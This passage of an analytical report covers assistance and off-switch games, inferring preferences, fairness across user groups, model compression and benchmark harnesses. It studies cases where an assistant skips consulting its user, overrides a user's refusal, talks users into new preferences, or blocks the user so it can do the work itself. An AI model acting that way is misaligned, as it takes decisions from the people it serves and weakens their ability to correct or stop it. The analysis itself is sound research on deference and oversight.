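If the user follows a fixed policy, the user becomes part of the assistant's environment and the game reduces to the formula above. A solution to the game is usually the best of all possible policies, whether or not a machine could compute it in time, so it corresponds to the ideal agent, $f_{\text{ideal}}$, rather than to a bounded-optimal program.

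### The off-switch game

The simplest assistance game concerns a single action. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot has three options. It can take the action at once, which is worth $U_a$ to the user. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know $U_a$, only how likely each value is.

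A user who never errs allows the action exactly when $U_a$ is at least 0. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$. Since $\max(U_a, 0)$ is never less than $U_a$ and never less than 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0),$$

and the robot does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off. If the action might be good and might be bad, waiting is strictly better, however confident the robot is.

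Suppose an action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. Proposing the action to a user who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the user stops it whenever it would do harm.

Now let the user give the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

$$6(1 - e) - 4.8e = 6 - 10.8e,$$

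which exceeds 1.2 only while $e$ is below about 0.44. The published game has no cost of asking, but questions take up users' time and attention. If a question costs $c$, asking pays only while $c$ is less than $4.8 - 10.8e$.

| User's error rate | Value of deferring, before the cost of asking | Highest cost at which asking still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 4.80 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 3.72 |
| 0.2 | 3.84 | 2.64 |
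| 0.3 | 2.76 | 1.56 |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | none |

A constant error rate is crude, because people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a user who allows the action with probability $\pi(U_a) = 1/(1 + \exp(-U_a/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors, most of them in unimportant cases. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the value of waiting minus that of the best alternative is

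$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how strongly the user's permission responds to the real value of the action, and $C$ is the event that the user overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the user is discerning. The second is the value that would be lost if overruling happened at random, as in a power cut. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its task and the toddler doesn't understand it, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

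*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error and proves that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

Providers that make an agent more uncertain to secure its deference can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what happens when a designer programs a robot for a population of customers. The customers gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about their preferences. Beyond that point, more uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but reduced its value to them, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

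### Why deference is not guaranteed

An agent that cares only about its user's preferences may decide not to consult the user, as Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking Alice first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she never errs. But her answer might mislead Rob because he mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob will book without asking if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

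Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could ignore the answer afterwards. In the +10/−12 case, an assistant that is free to ignore the user's answer obeys a "no" only while the user's error rate is below 0.44. Above that rate, the action has a positive expected value even after the user has refused it.

One reply is that an assistant which overrides a user's probable mistake is doing its job. Neth accepts this if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable, but thinks these beliefs are about as hard to specify as the objective they were supposed to replace. Wrong beliefs can leave users worse off. Suppose the assistant believes that the action is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and that users err 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8.9 and deferring 8.49, so it acts. Users get 1.2 on average, but would have got 4.92 if it had deferred.

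Neth's other argument concerns the value of learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that have no precise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid information. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it. An agent that gives any probability to updating incorrectly should sometimes refuse free information.

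This argument has less force against bounded optimality, because a program can ask for information without valuing it. It can contain a rule to ask before taking certain actions. If programs with such a rule serve users best in the given mix of cases, the bounded-optimal program will ask before those actions, whatever it would conclude about the value of learning. The designer's comparison of programs justifies asking, as Good's theorem does for an ideal reasoner. But the designer needs the right probabilities to make that comparison, so the difficulty about starting beliefs remains.

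Neth also stresses that one failure to defer could be irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A judge can include such harm in the utility function, and the resulting standard is sometimes stricter than a requirement to defer. If the bad outcome in the worked case has a utility of −1,000 instead of −12, acting at once is worth −394 and deferring is worth $6 - 406e$. With an error rate above about 1.5%, the best program doesn't even propose the action.

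An assistant can have good reason to act without asking even when its user is fully rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code is for. Code for 2.0 crashes a 1.0 machine. If the assistant always asks, a careful user on version 1.0 always refuses, even when the code would have worked. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs the code without asking.

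### What behaviour cannot reveal

An assistance game assumes some link between what users want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that observing behaviour alone can't establish this link. They model a person as a reward function, which specifies what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Given a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour.

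In the worked case, 60% of users want the action and users answer wrongly 10% of the time, so they approve 0.54 + 0.04 = 58% of proposals. If only 40% wanted it and users answered wrongly 90% of the time, they would still approve 0.04 + 0.54 = 58%. An assistant could not tell which case it was in from any number of answers, yet in the second case it should do the opposite of what users tell it.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest description of a person's behavior doesn't reveal what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. Among the simplest descriptions are one in which the person wants nothing and just behaves that way, and one in which every action is exactly what the person wanted. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length, so a description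 of a person pursuing a goal well is about as simple as one of a person pursuing the opposite goal badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a description people would accept is longer than the trivial ones, because it has to record each bias in detail.

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes regularly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what someone wants. In the worked case, assuming that users are right more often than wrong is enough to rule out the reversed description. A judge should ask a provider to state its assumptions, because not all of them can be tested with usage data, however much there is.

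An agent learning what its users want could assume that they make the best use of limited computation, which cognitive scientists call resource rationality. An example from Russell supports this assumption. Someone who loses at chess has made a mistake, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that assuming resource rationality can settle what people want. Biases may have been optimal in the environments in which people evolved, but working this out is extremely difficult, and it assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. It seems safer to use the idea only to predict when users are likely to err. An assistant could then rely less on a hurried answer about a long contract than on an answer about a familiar choice.

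Preferences can also change, and an assistant may be able to change them. Suppose the judge scores the +10/−12 action by what users want afterwards. An assistant that could talk the other 40% into liking the result would score 10 every time, more than the 6 it can get by asking users who never err. Scoring by earlier preferences removes the incentive to persuade them, but gives a good tutor no credit for interests that a pupil acquires later. Russell raises the same problem when he asks whether a machine should serve a person's present self or a future one. The judge has to decide which preferences count before comparing programs, because the choice affects which program is best.

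### When the assistant's own computation is limited

Thinking takes time, so an assistant may do better to ask. In the worked case, suppose users err 10% of the time and a question lowers the value to the user by 1, so asking is worth 4.92 − 1 = 3.92. The assistant could instead study the user's past choices. On its present machine, it would predict the user's wishes with a 20% error rate, and the delay would lower the value by 2. Studying would then be worth 6 − 2.16 − 2 = 1.84, so the best program asks. A faster machine might allow a more thorough study with a 5% error rate and a delay that lowers the value by only 0.5. Studying would then be worth 6 − 0.54 − 0.5 = 4.96, and the best program would stop asking. How often an assistant consults its users is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves them.

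A small machine may also be unable to represent how unsure it should be. Suppose nine in ten requests are routine, each with an action that is certain to be worth 10, and the remaining one in ten is the +10/−12 case. The penalties and error rates for asking are the same as before.

| Program | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 9.12 |
| Always asks | 7.59 |
| Asks only about the doubtful requests | 9.39 |

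If the machine can't tell the two kinds of request apart in time, its best program never asks the user, and 4% of requests end with a loss of 12. This program is bounded-optimal for the users' own utility, so users would be helped by a machine that could recognise doubtful requests, but not by a change of objective.

### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A user and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game about placing and breaking blocks. Only the user can see the plan. Each of the 1,100 positions in the space can hold one of ten block types, counting air. Both players gain a point when either makes a correct change and lose one when either makes a wrong change.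 The assistant cannot ask questions in words, so it has to infer the plan from what the user builds and corrects.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with a simulated user, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The assistants trained on the shared reward built only 0% to 2% of the house, although that reward measured exactly what the user wanted. In this report's terms, they had a program shortfall but no objective shortfall. The researchers think the assistants learned to do almost nothing because most of their changes early in training were wrong. Rewarding an assistant only for its own changes, and then also training it directly to place correct blocks, raised its share of the house to about 7%. But the researchers warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own changes could lead it to stop the user from building so that it can do the work itself.

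Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the user's next action, and a search through possible sequences of actions uses these predictions to find good moves. The network estimates the chance of each block type at each position, which takes far fewer numbers than storing a probability for each possible house. With the same simulated user, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the user's building actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training greatly reduced the computation needed and made no difference to the assistant's performance.

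The simulated user matters as much as the method. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared them with eight user models. The table gives the percentage of the house that real people and three of the models finished working alone.

| Builder | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25 | 42 | 80 | 95 |
| Model that maximises reward (PPO) | 79 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
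| Model that imitates recorded actions | 9 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
| Model that combines imitation with planning | 26 | 44 | 75 | 91 |

The model that assumes near-optimal behaviour is far too fast and predicts people's actions badly. Pure imitation predicts actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it falls behind. The researchers trained their final assistant with the combined model. That model needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant's help. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, the way developers first train chatbots, saved only about four actions.

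They then tested the final assistant with people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Some were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones.

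The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can learn a complicated goal by watching someone pursue it. It is an easy case in other ways, since each user had an exact plan that did not change and the researchers could score every block. They also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, because that method is hard to apply to single moves in the game.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to language models. One model would play a user with a task initially hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. A judge that had information on whether a booking existed would give a low score to the false confirmations that simulated users approved in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. But the judge's verdict would then be the stated objective, and the assistant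 could learn to exploit any mistakes the judge makes.

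## Choosing which people and cases count, and how much

The 1995 definition scores a program by its average performance over all the environments it may meet, so an agent can have the right objective and still serve some users badly. In that average, people count in proportion to how often the agent meets someone like them. A program short of memory or time may therefore score highest by giving up on rare cases. Even after the objective is settled, a judge still has to decide whose results to include, how much each counts, and whether an average is the right summary.

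### Two programs with the same score

Russell and Subramanian's three decision procedures show that the standard can rate programs equally even when they serve different users. Suppose again that the deadline, here the time a user can wait, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. Running $r_1$ and then $r_2$ ties with running $r_2$ alone for the best score, 0.25, so both programs are bounded-optimal.

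| How long the user can wait | Share of users | $r_2$ alone | $r_1$, then $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 30% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 to 7 seconds | 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 to 10 seconds | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Running $r_2$ alone returns nothing in 50% of episodes, while the sequence returns nothing in 20%. After a switch to the sequence, 30% of users gain 0.2 and another 20% lose 0.3. The gains and losses each average 0.06 across all users, so they cancel.

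The exact tie depends on these numbers. If $r_1$ had a quality of 0.19, the sequence would score 0.245, and the standard would require the program that leaves half the users with nothing.

### Giving up on a small group

Limited memory can have the same effect. Suppose a telephone agent answers questions in English and Welsh, and 95% of callers speak English. Its machine has room for any one of three programs, and the score is the share of callers who get a correct answer.

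| Program | English callers | Welsh callers | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-first | 90% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Shared | 86% | 70% | 85.2% |
| Equal | 75% | 74% | 75.0% |

The English-first program is bounded-optimal even though a correct answer counts the same whoever receives it. Compared with the shared program, it raises each English caller's chance of a correct answer by 4 percentage points and lowers each Welsh caller's by 50. It has no objective shortfall, because it maximises exactly what the judge chose to measure. The shared program is best only when Welsh callers make up more than about 7% of all callers.

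### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

A program with little memory may also have to treat different people alike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this kind of simplification harms disadvantaged groups when an agent ranks people for a limited number of places. They mention that one reason for using simple models is that complicated ones need more computation.

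In the model, each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. An applicant's true value depends only on the features, so two applicants with the same features have the same value whichever group they belong to. Group D is disadvantaged in that the ratio of A to D is higher among applicants with better features. The proofs also assume that different sets of applicants do not have the same average value by coincidence.

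A simple rule, such as a short decision tree, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the others. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average value as a score, and the rule admits people from the highest score down. Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure efficiency as the average value of those admitted and equity as the share of them who come from group D.

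"Simplicity Creates Inequity" proves that for any simple admission rule, some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable at every admission rate, and better on both measures at some rate. It also proves that if a simple rule ignores group membership, adding it raises efficiency and lowers equity.

Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 applicants differ only in their essays. Applicants with strong essays have a value of 10, and those with weak essays have a value of 4. Group A has 30 strong and 20 weak essays, and group D has 10 strong and 40 weak. Without the essays, every applicant has an expected value of 6.4, so the college fills its places by lottery, and on average half of those admitted come from D. The college could do better by putting the 10 strong applicants from D in their own cell, ranked ahead of everyone else.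 With 10 places, the average value of those admitted then rises to 10, and all of them come from D.

If the college instead looks at group membership but not essays, applicants from A score 7.6 on average and those from D score 5.2. With 50 places, it admits all of A and none of D. A college that read every essay would already know each applicant's value, so it would have no reason to look at the group.

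Reading every essay doesn't guarantee more equity, though. With 40 places, a college that admitted everyone with a strong essay would take only a quarter of its students from D, compared with half under the lottery. The better rule in the theorem is a specific one, and the machine may not have room to store a distinction it needs, so a simple rule can be bounded-optimal even though a better one exists. The theorem also covers only cells of this form, not neural networks, and only competition for places, not advice that an agent could give to everyone.

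The proof nevertheless suggests a check for agents that rank people. The proof works by finding a cell that contains disadvantaged applicants who are better than the cell's average, or advantaged applicants who are worse. A judge can look for the same kind of applicants and ask whether the machine has the capacity to distinguish them from the rest of the cell.

### What happens when providers shrink a model

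Providers fit models onto smaller machines by pruning, which removes some weights, and quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits. A compressed model is not necessarily the best program for the smaller machine, but compression experiments show who tends to lose when capacity shrinks.

In an early example, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of wrongly labelling men as blond rose by about 50%, compared with 6% for women. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and the researchers conclude that compression preserves average accuracy by performing worse on rare cases.

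In absolute terms, the error rate for men rose only from about 0.9% to 1.4%. The rate of the opposite error, failing to recognise blond hair, rose from about 19% to 27% for women and from 63% to 68% for men. Which group loses more therefore depends on which error the judge counts.

For language models, the clearest evidence concerns languages with little training data. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, tested five models on translation between English and 55 languages. When they reduced an 8-billion-parameter model to 2 bits per weight, its score for translating from English fell by about 2 points for Japanese and French but by 17 for Bengali and Malayalam. The scores are not strictly comparable across languages, but a gap this wide is hard to dismiss. At 4 bits, the two largest models rarely lost more than a point, so a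 provider can often save memory without this harm. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, reports that even at 4 bits, small models sometimes fail to produce valid answers in low-resource languages and some non-Latin scripts.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked them about well-known and obscure subjects. The compressed models still answered more questions correctly about well-known subjects, but they usually lost a larger share of their original accuracy on them. With one family of pruning methods, the share of original accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher on obscure subjects than overall. On another set of questions, the order of losses was less consistent.

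This result is evidence against a general rule that compression harms whatever is rare. It does not show that compression is safe for small groups of users, because obscure facts are different from uncommon users, and even a small loss in quality may be too much for a group that already got poor answers. None of these studies measured how well compressed models serve users of different backgrounds, so anyone judging an agent needs results for that agent's own users.

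### Averages, groups and minimums

The simplest choice is to keep the average, which gives every user the same weight. A caller who did not yet know which language they would speak would have the best chance of a correct answer with the English-first program. But real callers know their language, and the same 5% lose on every call. Averaging is better suited to risks that fall on different people each time than to losses that always fall on the same people.

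Reporting results by group lets the judge see differences that an average can hide, though it does not determine which program to choose. In one of the compressed models that Wu and colleagues tested, the preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points in examples about men and fell by about 4 in examples about women, while the overall figure hardly changed. Earlier, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) also found large changes for individual groups while the overall bias score stayed nearly constant.

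Small groups are hard to measure, however. For one model, Wu and colleagues estimated a rise of 37.5 points in stereotyped answers about people with Down's syndrome, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −17.3 to +74.4. In the telephone example, 1,000 randomly chosen calls would include only about 50 in Welsh, so a measured success rate of 70% for Welsh calls would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Testing about 320 Welsh calls would reduce the margin to about 5 points. A judge should therefore deliberately sample more cases from small groups and weight the results by each group's real share of cases when calculating the average.

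A stricter approach scores each program by its result for the group it serves worst. Russell and Subramanian use a similar idea in a weaker version of their standard, which compares programs by their lowest value over all environments of a given complexity. Worst-group scoring protects people whom an average would sacrifice, but it ignores losses to everyone else. In the telephone example, it selects the equal program, which scores 4 points higher than the shared one for Welsh callers and 11 points lower for English callers. To prefer the equal program on a weighted sum, a judge would have to count each Welsh caller as heavily as 52 English callers.

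Worst-group scores can also fail to distinguish between programs. Users who can wait less than 2 seconds get nothing from any sequence of the 1995 procedures, so all sequences have the same worst-group score. Dividing users into smaller groups makes it more likely that some group will get nothing from any program the machine can run.

Setting a minimum for every group avoids both problems. The judge excludes any program that gives some group less than the minimum, then picks the one with the highest average from the rest. With a minimum of 60%, the shared program wins. With a minimum of 80%, none of the three qualifies, so the provider needs a larger machine or a person to take some of the calls.

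The minimum still needs a justification. One natural choice is the level of service each group had before the agent was deployed, which would extend the do-nothing comparison from the average user to each group. This would not protect people who were already badly served, so a judge may want a higher minimum for them. The minimum also guarantees only a sufficient success rate for each kind of caller, not a good result on every call.

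For most agents, it seems best to set a minimum level of service for each group and score the average above that minimum. This prevents the program from abandoning any group, and it doesn't require large sacrifices for tiny gains. It also makes the judge state how much service each group is owed, whereas under worst-group scoring that depends on what the machine can deliver.

### People affected who are not users

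Suppose a booking agent reserves tables at several restaurants and cancels all but one at the last minute. Its user gains 1 unit from the extra choice, and the restaurants lose 3 units in total. The best program makes the extra bookings if only users count, but not if a unit of loss to a restaurant counts for more than a third as much as a unit of gain to the user.

Outsiders should arguably count for less than users. A lawyer is supposed to take the client's side, and the other side may have a lawyer too. This argument works only where outsiders can defend themselves, and it hardly justifies severe harm. Someone judging an agent could give outsiders less weight in ordinary competition and exclude programs that seriously harm them.

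Representing more people also takes computation. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models the people affected as points in a network, joined wherever one can influence another. An agent with limited resources must trade off how many people it distinguishes against how many steps ahead it traces consequences. It saves resources by grouping people, but in the model it must then treat everyone in a group identically. A booking agent that stores all restaurants as one group would treat cancelling on a six-table family business the same as cancelling on a large chain.

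A judge does not have to accept the agent's grouping. The judge's utility function can count the harm to the family business even if the program does not distinguish that business from the chain.

### What the affected parties would agree to

Contractualism here is the view that a decision is right if the people affected would agree to it under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems aim for such agreements and approximate them when finding the real ones would take too many resources. An agent could ask the people concerned, simulate their negotiation, or apply a rule that earlier negotiations produced.

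One of their formulas measures an arrangement $x$ by the Nash product, $\prod_i \Delta u_i(x)$. Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what person $i$ gains compared with having no agreement, and the formula multiplies the gains of everyone affected. The agent then chooses the method $m$ with the highest expected value of

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m),$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method arrives at and $C$ is the cost of using it, including computation and the effort of asking people.

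Because the gains are multiplied, a very small gain for one person brings down the whole product. With 95 English callers and 5 Welsh callers, none of whom would get answers without an agreement, each person's gain is their chance of a correct answer. The English-first program has a product of $0.90^{95} \times 0.20^5$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. The shared program has the highest product, $0.86^{95} \times 0.70^5$, or about $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. The equal program's product is far lower than either.

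The result depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement, and people with poor alternatives get less protection. Suppose the callers previously reached a person who correctly answered 80% of English questions and 10% of Welsh ones. The English-first program gives everybody a gain of 0.10, while the shared program gives English callers 0.06 and Welsh callers 0.60. English-first has the higher product because its gain is larger for most of the 100 callers. If the person had answered 30% of Welsh questions correctly, Welsh callers would lose under English-first and have no reason to agree to it, so the shared program would win.

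This approach has two practical advantages over an average. Anyone affected can be a party to the agreement, whether or not they are a user. It also does not need a common scale for everyone, as an average does, because rescaling one person's gains multiplies every product by the same number and so does not change the order of the arrangements.

The cost term removes this second advantage, because multiplying the gains by a constant changes how much they matter relative to the cost. With 100 callers, the products are so small that a difference in cost of one ten-millionth would be enough to reverse the choice between the English-first and shared programs. A judge would have to choose a scale on which gains and costs are comparable, because the formula doesn't provide one.

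Levine and colleagues tested the general idea with prompts. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file without permission when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, following the usual rule gave the right answer, and in the other half breaking it would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules wrote little but did poorly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose between the two methods were in between on both accuracy and amount of text.

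The researchers decided the right answers themselves, and for the hard cases they chose the answer that a simulated negotiation should recommend. Simulated negotiation therefore scored high partly because of how they defined a right answer. The experiment shows that a prompt can make models spend more effort on difficult cases, but it doesn't show that people would accept the results.

This standard is harder to use than an average for judging a whole agent. It requires everything an average does except a common scale, plus an estimate of each person's alternative. Approximations that take less computation often avoid this difficulty by using familiar methods. One uses fixed weights for people's welfare, and Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default, which gives an average again. The approach works better for single decisions that affect a few identifiable people,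 because the agent can ask them.

### When the real case mix differs from the assumed one

Russell and Subramanian's proofs assume that each episode comes from a fixed distribution, but real users may differ from the assumed ones. In the telephone example, if 15% of callers turn out to speak Welsh, the English-first program answers 79.5% of questions correctly and the shared program answers 83.6%.

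The tie between the 1995 programs also disappears when the deadlines change. If users can wait only between 0 and 6 seconds, $r_2$ alone scores 0.083 and the sequence scores 0.133. If nearly everyone can wait 5 to 7 seconds, $r_2$ alone is better. A judge can therefore choose between tied programs by asking in which direction the assumed case mix is more likely to be wrong.

Quantisation involves a similar assumption about cases. Several methods run a small sample of text, usually English, through the model to decide which weights need the most care. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) varied the sample's languages but not its size. With one method, average accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test was 48.9% with an English sample, 50.5% with a sample from 112 languages and 44.3% with a Swahili one. Yet the Swahili sample gave the best average on a test of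 logical inference between sentences. The gains from mixed samples are modest. Marie and Fujita found that the sample's language had almost no effect on translation at 4 bits, though matching the language helped at 2 bits.

Several signs in an agent's records can reveal a wrong case mix:

- The languages, topics or lengths of real requests differ from those in the assumed mix.
- The average falls while each group's score stays the same. The groups' shares have then changed, and the judge can recalculate the average for each program without new tests.
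- A group's own score falls. Its members may be bringing new kinds of request, and old test results for that group are no longer a safe guide.
- A compressed model disagrees more often with the full model. Hooker and colleagues found that the images on which the two disagreed were unusually hard and contained a high share of rare attributes. This check needs no information about who the users are, but it misses any mistake that both models make.

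A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether compression has made its answer wrong. Wu and colleagues found that when compression turned correct answers into wrong ones, the models' median confidence in the wrong answers often stayed around 0.4 to 0.6.

An agent can also change its own mix of cases. Suppose 150 of 1,000 callers speak Welsh, the provider runs the English-first program, and anyone who gets a wrong answer never calls again. That leaves 765 English speakers and 30 Welsh speakers. Welsh speakers are now less than 4% of callers, below the 5% the provider assumed, so English-first seems, from the call records, to be the best program. To find the mistake, the judge has to compare callers with the population the service is meant for and contact people who stopped calling.

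## Choosing the machine, the budget and who pays for computation

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program possible on its machine, so a judge who has settled on the users and the score must also specify the machine. For the 1995 chess program, it is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which has clear boundaries. An agent built on a language model has more parts: the weights, software that decides what the model remembers, tools it can call, and sometimes people who take over hard cases. Somebody also sets a computation budget for each request, and the person who benefits may not be the one who pays.

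### Where the machine ends and the program begins

A harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory, can matter more than how much reasoning the model does. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of turn-based puzzle games. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

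| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

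Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth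 as many output tokens.

Whether these results show a failure of bounded optimality depends on whether the harness counts as part of the program or part of the machine. If it is part of the program, the two runs compare two programs built on the same weights. Anyone who ships the Standard version gives up 37 points they could have had without using more resources, so that agent is not bounded-optimal for this score. If the harness is part of the machine, 62.7% might be the highest score any weights can reach on it, and the same agent might be bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian define the machine as a fixed interpreter but do not say who chooses it.

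The machine includes only what the people who built the agent could not change. They could have changed the software around the weights, so that software counts as part of the program. Otherwise a provider could excuse any weakness in its software by calling the software part of the machine.

A judge should measure the agent in the form that users get and compare it with the best known setup that runs on the same budget. OpenAI uses both memory features in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, so the adapter result is closer to what users of those products get. A company that calls the model through its own software and discards the reasoning gives its customers something closer to the Standard result. Its agent should still be compared with the 99.9% score, because any developer can use the features behind that score, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*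 points out.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, as ARC Prize intends. The Next Web says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

A high score with a special harness may also reflect what its builders knew about the test. The Decoder reports that in experiments with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's two memory features are not specific to any game, so this objection applies less to them. A judge can guard against this problem by drawing test cases from the agent's real case mix and keeping them from the people who build the harness.

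Tools raise a similar problem. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. A user who wants a job done has less reason to separate the model's performance from that of its tools, as long as the judge lets competing programs use the same tools.

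Human help also belongs in the budget. Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 calls correctly and passes the other 30 to staff, who get 27 right. The service gets 97 right in total, but it needs enough staff for 30 calls. Another agent passes only 10 calls to staff, and its service gets 93 right. If the provider can pay staff for just 10 calls, the first service cannot run as described, so its score of 97 should not count against the second.

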